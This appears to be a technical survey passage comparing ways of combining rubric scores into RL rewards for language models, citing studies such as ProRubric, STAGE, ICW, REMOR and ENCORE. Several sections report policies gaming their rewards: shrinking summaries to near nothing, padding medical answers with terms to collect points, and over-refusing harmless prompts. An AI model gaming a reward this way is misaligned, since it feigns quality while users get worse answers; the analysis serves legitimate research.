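Suppose the policy chooses between two responses, one with 4s throughout and one with a 1 for candor and 5s elsewhere. The second gets 0.183 more reward, so each update adds 0.183η to its log-odds until the policy writes almost nothing else. The covariance between candor and reward is −0.034 when the two responses are equally likely, but only −0.007 when one of them has a probability of 0.05. A covariance near zero can therefore mean either that candor and reward don't conflict or that the policy has already almost stopped writing the more candid response.

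Lu and Jiang looked for interference between objectives in small models, using six datasets and nine existing ways of combining objectives. The simplest was a weighted sum with fixed, equal weights. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on math problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, accuracy rose to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, while clarity rose by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so they also trained the model on accuracy alone. In that run, accuracy finished at 0.535 after falling 0.059 from its peak, compared with 0.141 in the combined run. Most of the loss in the combined run therefore came from training on the three objectives together.

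On the other tasks, the policy earned the reward by shortening its outputs. On programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On news summaries, coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. The summaries' faithfulness score rose because a four-token summary has little content that could be unfaithful to the article.

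Whether interference occurs depends heavily on the model. Across three models and ten methods (the nine plus Lu and Jiang's own), 19 of 30 math runs showed interference, and 18 of those used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the equal-weight sum showed interference, and it showed none when trained with GRPO. A good result with one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the result with another. Lu and Jiang's definition of interference could also serve as an alarm that goes off when one objective has fallen from its peak by more than a noise margin and more than 15% of its range, while another has improved.

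The covariance is a less reliable warning sign. On an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined reward on about 42% of prompts, and it ended 0.04 below its starting value while constraint following gained 0.19. But on the math problems, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was negative on almost no prompts. Coverage of the news articles collapsed with a negative covariance on only 1.9% of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the rule describing only one update, but that can't be the full explanation, because if the covariance is positive at every step, the rule predicts an improvement at every step. Something the rule leaves out must have lowered the scores. Real updates change a network's shared parameters instead of each response's probability separately, and the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Plotting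 the criterion itself on held-out prompts is safer.

COVER, a proposed remedy, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance stays below a target. With the highest target tested, accuracy ended with 74% of the weight on the math problems. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER works best when an objective declines gradually, and it didn't prevent the collapse in summary coverage.

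### A high total with a severe gap

A criterion can cause trouble without falling if its score starts low and stays low while the reward comes from criteria that already scored well. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a scale from 0 to 10, calling criteria hard if the untrained model scored below 5 on them and easy if it scored above 8.5. The table shows mean scores on general prompts for the smallest and largest of the paper's three models.

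| Model | Training | All criteria | Hard | Easy | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 8.21 | 3.24 | 9.37 | 463 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed weights | 8.48 | 5.24 | 9.51 | 1,351 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Focal Reward | 8.52 | 5.71 | 9.50 | 1,083 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 8.42 | 2.74 | 9.32 | 681 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fixed weights | 8.69 | 4.27 | 9.46 | 3,473 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Focal Reward | 8.70 | 4.56 | 9.45 | 2,348 |

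After training with fixed weights, the larger model averaged 8.69 overall but only 4.27 on the hard criteria, where 29.4% of its responses cleared the paper's threshold. The overall mean is high despite this because most criteria aren't hard. It also obscures the difference between the two training methods, which is 0.01 overall but 0.29 on the hard criteria.

The hard criteria improved more under fixed weights than the easy ones, which had almost no room to improve, so the figures don't show that fixed weights neglect hard criteria altogether. Some of that gain may be an artefact of the sorting, because criteria chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when measured again. Averages over groups of criteria also don't show how many individual responses combine a high total with a severe gap. Huang and colleagues give an example of such a response. The prompt asked for role play in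 the first person, and a fluent, detailed response ranked highly under the fixed weights although it wasn't in the first person.

Their method, Focal Reward, shifts weight towards criteria on which even the best current responses do badly. For each rollout group, it takes these steps:

1. Compute every response's reward with the original weights.
2. Average the scores on each criterion across the group, counting high-reward responses more, and divide by the maximum score. The result, P, is the criterion's saturation.
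3. Multiply each original weight by (1 − P)², and rescale the weights to their original total. (A small constant keeps the factor above zero.)
4. Compute the rewards again with the new weights.

If three equally weighted criteria have saturations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the factors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25, and the new weights are about 3%, 13% and 83%. These experiments compared pairs of responses by their weighted totals and based the reward on the number of wins and losses.

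Focal Reward raised the three models' averages over six benchmarks by 2.0 to 2.4 points compared with uniform weights. Huang and colleagues report that it beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, but that count uses the better of two versions of the method each time. The version that starts from uniform weights lost one comparison, 59.83 to 60.23. The method assumes that a low score means there is room to improve, so if the judge gives every math answer a low score for creativity, most of the weight will move to creativity.

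### Responses grow to collect points

In the table above, training with fixed weights made responses three to five times as long. Extra text can raise the score on one criterion without lowering the others, unless a criterion penalizes padding.

The developers of a medical model tested how much the form of the reward contributes to this. The model answers questions from patients and clinicians, and another language model had written a list of weighted criteria for each question. The developers ran one stage of reinforcement learning twice, once with explicit aggregation and once with implicit aggregation, in which the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. After 200 steps, they tested both versions on HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations) and HealthBench Professional (525 physician-written conversations).

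| Test | Aggregation | Score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Explicit | 56.19 | 3.82 |
| HealthBench Hard | Implicit | 50.50 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | Explicit | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| HealthBench Professional | Implicit | 64.07 | 53.45 |

Explicit aggregation led on both tests before the adjustment but trailed on both after it. During training, its answers grew to about twice the length of the others.

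The length adjustment subtracts 7.84 points on HealthBench Hard and 2.94 on HealthBench Professional for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. Judging from the scores, answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 8,700 characters with explicit aggregation and 4,400 with implicit aggregation. The drop from 56.19 to 3.82 reflects a heavy penalty on very long answers and doesn't mean that the answers had become worthless. Implicit aggregation would still rank higher under a much smaller penalty. Explicit aggregation would keep its lead only if the adjustment subtracted less than about 1.3 points per 1,000 extra characters on HealthBench Hard or 0.9 on HealthBench Professional.

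The developers suggest that responses grew longer with explicit aggregation because each unmet criterion is still worth points, so the policy keeps adding text to earn them. With implicit aggregation, once an answer is good enough, meeting another criterion may not change the judge's overall score. At step 200, responses met 89.6% of the positive criteria with explicit aggregation and 72.9% with implicit aggregation. The developers ran most configurations only once, so the exact figures could change in a repeat, though a twofold difference in length is unlikely to be chance.

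A reward soup with a fixed list of general criteria doesn't give the model dozens of specific items to mention. But multi-aspect analysis, knowledge recitation, balanced perspectives and step-by-step explanation tend to favor longer answers. These make up 4/15 of the reward, and none of the fifteen criteria rewards brevity.

### Scores rise and answers get worse

Longer answers aren't always worse, so length alone can't show that a run has gone wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests answer quality with criteria that the policy never trained on. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions, most with 20 to 30 pass-or-fail criteria, and used a weighted sum of the results as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of available points that answers earn on HealthBench's detailed, question-specific criteria,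 which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that practicing physicians wrote, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the emergency referral in too much text.

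Two judge models also compared answers without seeing any criteria. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of the pairs it decided and the other in 94%. Both preferred the trained policy strongly in writing and less strongly in dialogue. In science they disagreed almost completely, with the untrained model winning 1% of the pairs with one judge and 90% with the other. The first judge favored the longer science answers for their completeness, while the second rated the added completeness as not worth the length. A second judge can have its own length preference, so it is useful mainly for flagging answers for a person to read.

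The paper's most practical test needs no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
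| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

The last row gives a rough idea of the noise in the scores. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by no more than a paraphrase raised it, while adding a medical term raised it substantially. Training on this reward therefore gives a policy an incentive to add medical terms and little incentive to get the main decision right. Anyone using a reward soup could check for this before a run by making the same kinds of edits to a few hundred responses, such as replacing an admission of ignorance with a confident guess.

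### How much of the damage comes from summing

The researchers attribute the problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria compensate for a missed critical one. To test this, they changed one part of the training at a time. The figures below are for the 4-billion-parameter model. All except those for the untrained model are averages over three runs.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters |
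|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Sum, plus a criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |

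Scoring the criteria in all-or-nothing groups recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and using a single overall score recovered 10.7. The wording of the criteria stayed the same, so roughly a third of the loss comes from summing them one by one.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and deducted points for needless tests, but the result was no better than with the original weights. This suggests that choosing a reward soup's weights more carefully may not fix a run in which the policy collects easy points.

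The choice of criteria matters about as much as the summing. The new criterion in the last row required the policy to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It raised appropriateness by 8.2 points even though the reward was still a sum, but this estimate is generous because the criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The new criterion also partly penalized length. Under it, the training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, 82% after the researchers added medical terms, and only 57% after they instead deleted the key sentence.

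Results in other fields support the view that criteria matter. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a particular quantity, naming an item didn't raise the reward. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science, compared with 28.9 in medicine on the same general test. Grouping the original science criteria recovered little of that drop. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points with the plain weighted sum, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

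The effect of length is harder to isolate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that length isn't the cause, because halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. In the run with a strong KL penalty, answers shrank to 4,100 characters and appropriateness rose to 49.3. That run also learned less, as its coverage shows, so it doesn't prove that brevity made the difference. Length can't explain everything, though, because the table shows very different appropriateness scores for runs with answers of 10,000 to 12,000 characters.

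Better evidence that the judge was too lenient about long answers comes from comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the researchers' main evaluator, with a judge from the same family as the training judge. On the physicians' criteria, the same-family judge passed an answer that DeepSeek failed in 27.5% of cases before training and in 44% to 46% after it. The policy had learned to write answers that did better with one family of judges than with the other. Appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points on the same-family judge's scores, compared with 28.1 on DeepSeek's, so the size of the loss depends on the judge, although both scored a decline. DeepSeek's verdicts agreed with physicians' nearly as well as the average physician's did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

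Another result suggests that the criteria do less harm when used to filter answers than when used as a training target. The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate released answers, each of which had scored best of six on such criteria. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above that of the untrained model. Picking the best of six finished answers optimizes a flawed score far less strongly than hundreds of updates aimed at raising it.

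### Groups of criteria that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, keeps the requirements but scores them in groups. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as recognising an emergency and explaining the next tests. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause naming a fault that makes the whole group fail. The judge gives each group a single pass or fail, and a group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

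Suppose a group has five equally weighted criteria and the policy meets each one independently with probability q. In a plain sum, a small increase in the probability of meeting one criterion always adds a fifth of the group's weight per unit of probability. In an all-or-nothing group, it adds q⁴ of the weight per unit, because the criterion counts only if the other four are also met. The value of q⁴ is 0.13 when q is 0.6 and 0.81 when q is 0.95. All-or-nothing scoring therefore makes isolated easy points less valuable and the last missing requirement much more valuable.

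ProRubric scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, the latter 10.8 points higher than with the weighted sum. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain in appropriateness was 16.3 points. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while grouping without rewriting recovered at most 3.2, so both the rewriting and the grouping mattered there. Adding the criterion for appropriateness to ProRubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 43.1.

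That is still 11 points below the untrained model. ProRubric adds up the scores of its groups, so the model can still raise its reward by adding material that completes another group, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters. A moderate KL penalty helped ProRubric much more than it helped the plain sum. With β at 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. ProRubric did slightly worse than the sum (61.1 against 62.9) on a test of research questions, where the user wants a long, complete list.

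The all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. Giving each group of criteria partial credit on a four-level scale worked about as well, with an appropriateness of 36.3. Merging all the criteria into a single pass-or-fail group gave an appropriateness of 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. In that version, every response received the same reward in 63% to 66% of rollout groups, so most of the computation did not help train the policy.

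### What to log

The damage can come early. In a repeat of the weighted-sum runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. It is therefore worth recording the following from the start, on the same held-out prompts each time:

- Each criterion's mean and spread. A fall from the peak is a sign of interference, and a spread near zero means that the criterion no longer distinguishes between responses.
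- The correlation between each pair of criteria. A negative value shows a trade-off. If all the correlations rise together, the judge may be scoring its general impression.
- The share of rollout groups that are wasted because every response has the same reward, measured on the training prompts.
- Response length, including sudden drops. A four-token summary is as bad a sign as a 10,000-character reply to a short question.
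- The lowest score in each response and the criterion it belongs to. The share of responses with a reward above 0.85 and a 1 on any criterion is a direct count of severe gaps.
- The verdicts of a second judge from a different model family, on criteria that aren't part of the reward. When the two judges start to disagree more often, a person should read the responses they disagree about, along with some of those that have the highest rewards.

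## How equal weights have performed against other choices

The signs in the previous section can show that a run has gone wrong, but not whether different weights would have helped. Testing that requires comparing runs that differ only in how they combine the scores. Few published comparisons do this, because the criteria, the judge's prompt or the order of training usually changes along with the weights.

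### STAGE against the reward soup

Tong and colleagues used the reward soup as a baseline for their method, STAGE. This method changes the equal-weight average by introducing the criteria gradually and giving more weight to those on which a response scores badly.

STAGE begins with a 50-step trial run on all fifteen criteria to rank them by difficulty. A criterion counts as hard if its scores improved little or fluctuated a lot. Creativity, reasoning quality and numerical sensitivity were the hardest, while helpfulness, clarification behavior, question answering and ethical compliance were the easiest. The main run adds the criteria one at a time, hardest first, without dropping any. A new criterion enters once the average scores on all the current ones have stayed close to their best values in that stage, or after 100 steps at the latest. Because the main run lasts only 600 steps, most stages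 must have ended well before 100 steps for all fifteen criteria to enter. The easy criteria, including ethical compliance, entered last and had the least training.

Within each stage, the weights depend on the response's own scores:

w_i = exp(1 − r_i) / Σ exp(1 − r_j)

where the sum runs over the criteria admitted so far. A criterion with a mapped score of 0 gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of one with a score of 1, and the ratio can't go higher. Take the response from earlier sections that has a 1 for candor and 5s on everything else. With all fifteen criteria active, candor's weight rises from 0.067 to 0.163, and the reward falls from 0.933 to 0.837. That is still more than the 0.75 for a response with 4s throughout. If the response also had a 1 on a second criterion, its reward would fall to 0.705 and it would lose. Under equal weights, it could get the lowest score on three criteria and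 still win. STAGE therefore limits compensation but doesn't prevent it.

Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3-8B-Instruct with PPO on 20,000 prompts. Their baselines included the reward soup and implicit aggregation, which uses one overall score for each response. GPT-5-chat scored the trained models on 16 benchmark columns. The table gives the published averages and the averages without two columns from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals.

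| Training | Qwen, all 16 | Qwen, other 14 | Llama, all 16 | Llama, other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.78 | 34.40 | 52.38 | 55.25 |
| Equal weights | 39.18 | 40.87 | 56.71 | 59.34 |
| One overall score | 39.32 | 40.67 | 57.59 | 59.44 |
| STAGE | 44.81 | 40.29 | 62.93 | 60.57 |

Averaged over all 16 columns, STAGE leads the reward soup by 5.6 points with Qwen and 6.2 with Llama. Nearly all of this lead comes from the two OR-Bench columns. Without them, STAGE trails by 0.6 points with Qwen and leads by 1.2 with Llama. One of the two columns covers toxic prompts, where STAGE raised Qwen's score to 88.95, compared with 47.45 for the reward soup. The other covers harmless prompts that look unsafe, where a high score means few refusals. Qwen scored 63.92 there with STAGE and 7.32 with the reward soup.

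A company whose chatbot keeps refusing harmless questions might value this improvement more than most of the other columns. But it is an improvement in one kind of behavior and may not extend to all needless refusals. On MorBench, a separate test of safe but challenging prompts, Qwen scored only 10.48 with STAGE and 1.75 with the reward soup.

Results in the other columns are mixed. STAGE was ahead on 9 of the 14 with each model, sometimes by less than a point. With Qwen, the reward soup did much better at recognising hateful and offensive language, scoring 69.98 to STAGE's 52.07. Many of the columns are classification tasks of this kind, such as detecting spam or fake reviews, and the untrained Qwen scored about 50 on most of them. These tasks are an indirect test of a policy trained for candor, creativity and helpfulness.

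Each figure comes from a single training run and an automatic judge, with no human evaluation. Tong and colleagues repeated the Qwen evaluation with the judge used in training, and STAGE again had the highest average. The averages without OR-Bench also followed the same pattern, at 40.66 for the reward soup and 40.50 for STAGE. However, STAGE's score for recognising unreliable news fell from 61.58 to 56.46 with the change of judge, so a gap of a few points on one measure is weak evidence of a real difference. Repeating the evaluation with a second judge also doesn't show how much the results would change in a second training run.

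### What caused STAGE's lead

Tong and colleagues also trained Qwen with adaptive weights but without STAGE's stability checks or its hard-to-easy order. This version scored 88.24 and 51.47 on the two OR-Bench columns, so most of the gain there appeared without those two parts. On the other 14 columns it averaged 37.17, nearly four points below the reward soup.

The paper gives this version's average over all 16 columns as 38.13, but the column scores average 41.25. Adding the stability checks raised the average to 42.22, a gain of about one point from the corrected figure or four from the printed one. The hard-to-easy order then added 2.6 points.

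Tong and colleagues did not test adaptive weights on all fifteen criteria from the start, leaving that to future work. Without that run, it is unclear whether STAGE's lead comes from changing the weights or from introducing the criteria gradually. *JudgePanel* (2026) offers some outside support for adaptive weights, reporting that they did better than fixed weights. However, the model in training was itself a judge, and the reward weights followed the average score on each reward rather than the scores of each response.

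Introducing criteria gradually doesn't always help. In one baseline, the policy trained on one criterion at a time and dropped each before starting the next. The policy's average score fell to 6.63 with Qwen and 23.05 with Llama, far below the untrained models. The baseline also used prompts from a different source at each stage, so dropping criteria may not be the only cause of the decline.

The two simplest baselines, the reward soup and the single overall score, scored within a point of each other with both models, so asking the judge for fifteen separate scores gave the trained policy no clear advantage on these benchmarks over asking for one.

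Tong and colleagues tried to build training data from pairs in which one response did at least as well as the other on all fifteen criteria. From 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each, they got fewer than 2,000 usable examples. This suggests that weights could matter a great deal, because they can decide which response ranks higher when each is better on some criteria.

### The same criteria with different weights

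In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) changed only the weights. Each prompt had its own list of yes/no criteria, and every method used the same verdicts from the same judge.

Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), asks a language model which of two criteria matters more for the prompt, and repeats this for every pair in both orders. The answers fill a matrix A. The entry a_ij is α if criterion i matters more than criterion j, 1/α if it matters less, and 1 if neither matters more or if the answer changes with the order. The weights are the solution of

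A w = λ w

where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the comparisons are consistent, the ratio of any two weights equals the matching entry in A. With α = 3 and one criterion that matters more than two equally important ones, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the answers contradict one another too much, the model compares all the pairs again.

The table shows how often each set of weights gave the higher score to the response with the better label, averaged over the paper's six benchmarks.

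| How the weights were set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| A language model assigned numbers directly | 73.2% |
| Labels such as "essential" and "optional" | 74.5% |
| Lower weights for correlated criteria | 74.7% |
| ICW | 75.7% |

Equal weights came last, but not by much. Asking a model for numerical weights gained almost nothing on average and lowered accuracy on two of the six benchmarks. The fourth method only reduces double counting and ignores importance, yet it gained 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for ICW. Much of the weakness of equal weights may therefore come from overlapping criteria, and grouping those criteria would address that without anyone judging their importance.

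On one chat benchmark, the choice of judge affected accuracy more than the choice of weights. Equal-weight accuracy ranged from 66.8% to 74.0% across five judges, while ICW's gain over equal weights ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 points. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may inflate ICW's gain. They report that ICW still beat the strongest alternative on average over four benchmarks at every α of 2 or more, so tuning alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

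They then used GRPO to train three models on each kind of reward. The next table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following.

| Model | Untrained | Equal weights | Lower weights for correlated criteria | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.71 | 19.07 | 20.42 | 23.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.08 | 33.83 | 36.48 | 37.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.14 | 43.70 | 45.81 | 46.39 |

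Equal weights improved every model, but ICW improved each one more. ICW also scored higher than equal weights on the other two benchmarks, though sometimes only slightly. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, ICW scored 58.05 on Arena-Hard after a correction for style, and equal weights scored 56.88. The published table doesn't include the spread between runs, but ICW was ahead for all three models. This is the best evidence here that using equal weights in training can give worse results than an alternative.

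This result contrasts with the medical experiment in the previous section, where tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't make answers more appropriate. The two experiments differ in their prompts, weights and tests, so both results may be right. Better weights can help with ordinary instructions without stopping a policy from gaining easy points in long medical answers.

Another drawback of ICW is that it needs K(K − 1) comparisons per prompt for K criteria, which is 210 for fifteen criteria, or 420 if the model has to repeat the comparisons. Sampling more responses to a prompt doesn't add comparisons, because they all share the same weights. Someone with one fixed list of criteria could also make the comparisons once for each type of prompt, or choose the weights by hand.

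### When the criteria change too

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. One was a small reward soup that scored every response on correctness, completeness, concision and practical helpfulness, with equal weights. The other two used criteria written for each prompt. The explicit version weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding common pitfalls at 0.9. In the implicit version, the judge read the same criteria with their labels and gave one score from 1 to 10.

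The four generic criteria did worse than the criteria written for each prompt, and the implicit version did best overall. The runs also differed in the number and content of the criteria, so these results don't show that equal weights were the problem. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the content of the generic criteria, arguing that these miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes people usually make on it.

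A smaller experiment in the same paper supports them. It used 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench and 1,000 others for testing.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score without criteria | 23.9% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |

Removing the labels made all the criteria count equally, and the score rose by 1.6 points. That gain may be noise, since a run with apparently the same set-up as the third row scored 35.9% in another of the paper's experiments, but in either case the labels didn't help. Using criteria at all raised the score by more than ten points, and training on all of them worked better than training on only the essential ones.

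In Yang and colleagues' test, labels of this kind raised ranking accuracy by 1.5 points over equal weights, but a gain in ranking pairs of finished answers may not be enough to produce a better policy. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) also found that weights made little difference, using a different pair of rewards: how well a response met a supplied list of criteria, and how well it met a list the policy had written itself. When the ratio of their weights was changed from 5:3 to 1:1 and 3:5, results differed by no more than 1.3%.

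### Weights fitted to people's votes

An alternative to equal weights is to ask people which responses they prefer and fit the weights to their answers. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) did this for a model that writes peer reviews of scientific papers, and compared the fitted weights with equal weights.

Taechoyotin and Acuna's reward had nine parts. Eight measured how much of a review consisted of sentences of a certain kind, such as criticism, examples or suggestions. The ninth, METEOR, measured how closely the review's wording matched the paper's. None of the nine came from an LLM judge that scored whole responses. They fitted the weights to votes between pairs of reviews, with only 130 samples for cross-validation, and scaled them to add up to nine, so equal weights would be 1 each. METEOR received 8.67, suggestions 0.16, importance and relevance 0.11, and each of the other six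 0.01.

Part of this imbalance comes from the scores' different scales. METEOR scores were typically between 0.02 and 0.07, while most of the others were several times higher, so METEOR needed a large weight to have any effect. But after training on the fitted weights, METEOR contributed about 82% of the policy's reward, compared with less than 1% under equal weights. Equal weights therefore didn't give the nine scores equal influence either.

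Each policy did better on the reward it had trained on, as one would expect.

| Reviews by | Reward with equal weights | Reward with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.654 | 0.285 |
| Policy trained with equal weights | 3.884 | 0.470 |
| Policy trained with fitted weights | 2.614 | 0.670 |

These figures can't show which policy writes better reviews. Taechoyotin and Acuna read samples and preferred the equal-weight policy. The other policy's reviews were often long, repetitive and hard to follow, which they attribute to the emphasis on METEOR. They acknowledge that there were few votes and that experts should repeat the comparison without knowing which policy wrote which review.

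The fitted weights failed because they made a close match to the paper's wording most of the reward, and the policy could raise that match by repeating more of the paper. Among the reviews that people voted on, a close match may have shown that the reviewer had engaged with the paper. But a measure that helps tell existing reviews apart can still be a bad target for writing new ones. The voters' tastes are also questionable. Peer reviews are partly meant to criticize, yet an unconstrained fit gave criticism a negative weight. Taechoyotin and Acuna considered negative weights unreasonable and ruled them out in the final version.

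### Weights from the spread of the ratings

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on equal weights without votes on which rules mattered most. They had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and checked how often each rule's ratings favored the response that people preferred. Rules with more widely spread ratings matched people's preferences less often.

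They measured spread by entropy,

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of responses with rating s. Entropy is zero when every response gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to exp(−H/2). This is a mild adjustment. On a five-point scale with natural logarithms, entropy can't exceed 1.61, so no rule can have more than 2.24 times the weight of another.

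Li and colleagues trained a reward model to predict all ten ratings. They tested different weights for the ratings on RewardBench's safety tasks, where the model has to pick the better of two responses.

| Weights | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule chosen at random | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

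ENCORE beat equal weights by 3.0 points with the first base model and 5.4 points with the second. Random weights also beat equal weights with the second model, by 2.9 points, so entropy doesn't explain all of the 5.4-point gain. Much of each gain came from a single task. The first model improved from 79.4% to 91.9% on questions that a system shouldn't answer, and the second improved from 42.0% to 68.8% on safe questions that a system should answer. Most other task scores were close to 100% with any of the weights.

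Li and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that a high-entropy rule resembles random guessing. That is plausible for a noisy rule, but a judge's ratings can also spread out because the responses really differ. If a judge gives every response a 5 on some criterion, the scores have zero entropy and the policy can't learn from them, yet ENCORE would give that criterion the largest weight. In a reward soup, this could easily happen with ethical compliance on everyday prompts. DVAO assumes the opposite, that a wide spread is a sign of something to learn.

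Li and colleagues also tested the ENCORE weights only in the reward model, without training a policy on them, so it is unknown whether these weights resist reward hacking better than equal weights do.

### The older case for equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A proper linear model predicts an outcome with weights that fit past data as closely as possible. An improper one uses weights chosen some other way, such as equal weights. Dawes compared the two on problems like using admissions data to predict how well graduate students would do.

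Equal weights predicted how faculty would later rate graduate students in Oregon with a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.38 for fitted weights on new cases and 0.19 for human judges. Fitted weights did better with more data, reaching 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights in telling neurosis from psychosis in 861 patients. Fitted weights pick up accidents of the sample, which matter more when the sample is small, while equal weights don't depend on the sample at all. REMOR has few votes and nine parts, which is close to the case where Dawes would expect fitting to go wrong.

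There is also a mathematical reason why the exact weights often matter little. Suppose that K criteria have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ. If the weights w_i add up to one, the correlation between the weighted sum and the equal-weight average is

√[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K) / (ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ w_i²)]

The table applies this to fifteen criteria.

| Correlation ρ | Five criteria count triple | One criterion has half the weight |
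|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

When the criteria are moderately correlated, tripling the weight of five of them barely changes the ranking. This may be why several weighting methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison gained only a point or two. It also fits the ENCORE results, where random weights did nearly as well as equal weights, or better.

Dawes's argument applies only partly to a reward soup. It requires choosing relevant variables and knowing which direction is better for each, and a judge's list of criteria usually meets that condition. But Dawes also standardised the variables before adding them, so that one unit meant one standard deviation on each. A plain average of judge scores doesn't do this, so criteria whose scores vary more can have much more influence. MO-GRPO is closer to Dawes's model in this respect, because it divides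 each criterion by its standard deviation.

A high correlation can also come from the judge. If the halo effect raises every score together, all weightings give similar results. The formula then shows that changing the weights won't help, but every weighting, including the equal-weight average, can be wrong in the same way.

The larger difference is that training a policy on the weights changes it, whereas using weights for prediction didn't change the students in Dawes's examples. A correlation of 0.98 describes the responses that the policy writes now, and the two weightings can still disagree on a few of them, such as an answer with a fabricated claim and high scores on everything else. If such answers earn high rewards, training makes them more common, and the correlation measured at the start may no longer hold. Dawes's findings are a good reason not to fit fifteen weights to a small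 set of votes, but a much weaker reason to expect that equal weights will remain safe after hundreds of updates.

### Plain sums in multi-task learning

Researchers had a similar argument about training one network for several tasks, such as recognising the objects in a picture and estimating how far away they are. The simplest method minimises the sum of the tasks' losses. Since the tasks' gradients can conflict, researchers developed optimisers that adjust the gradients or the tasks' weights at each step.

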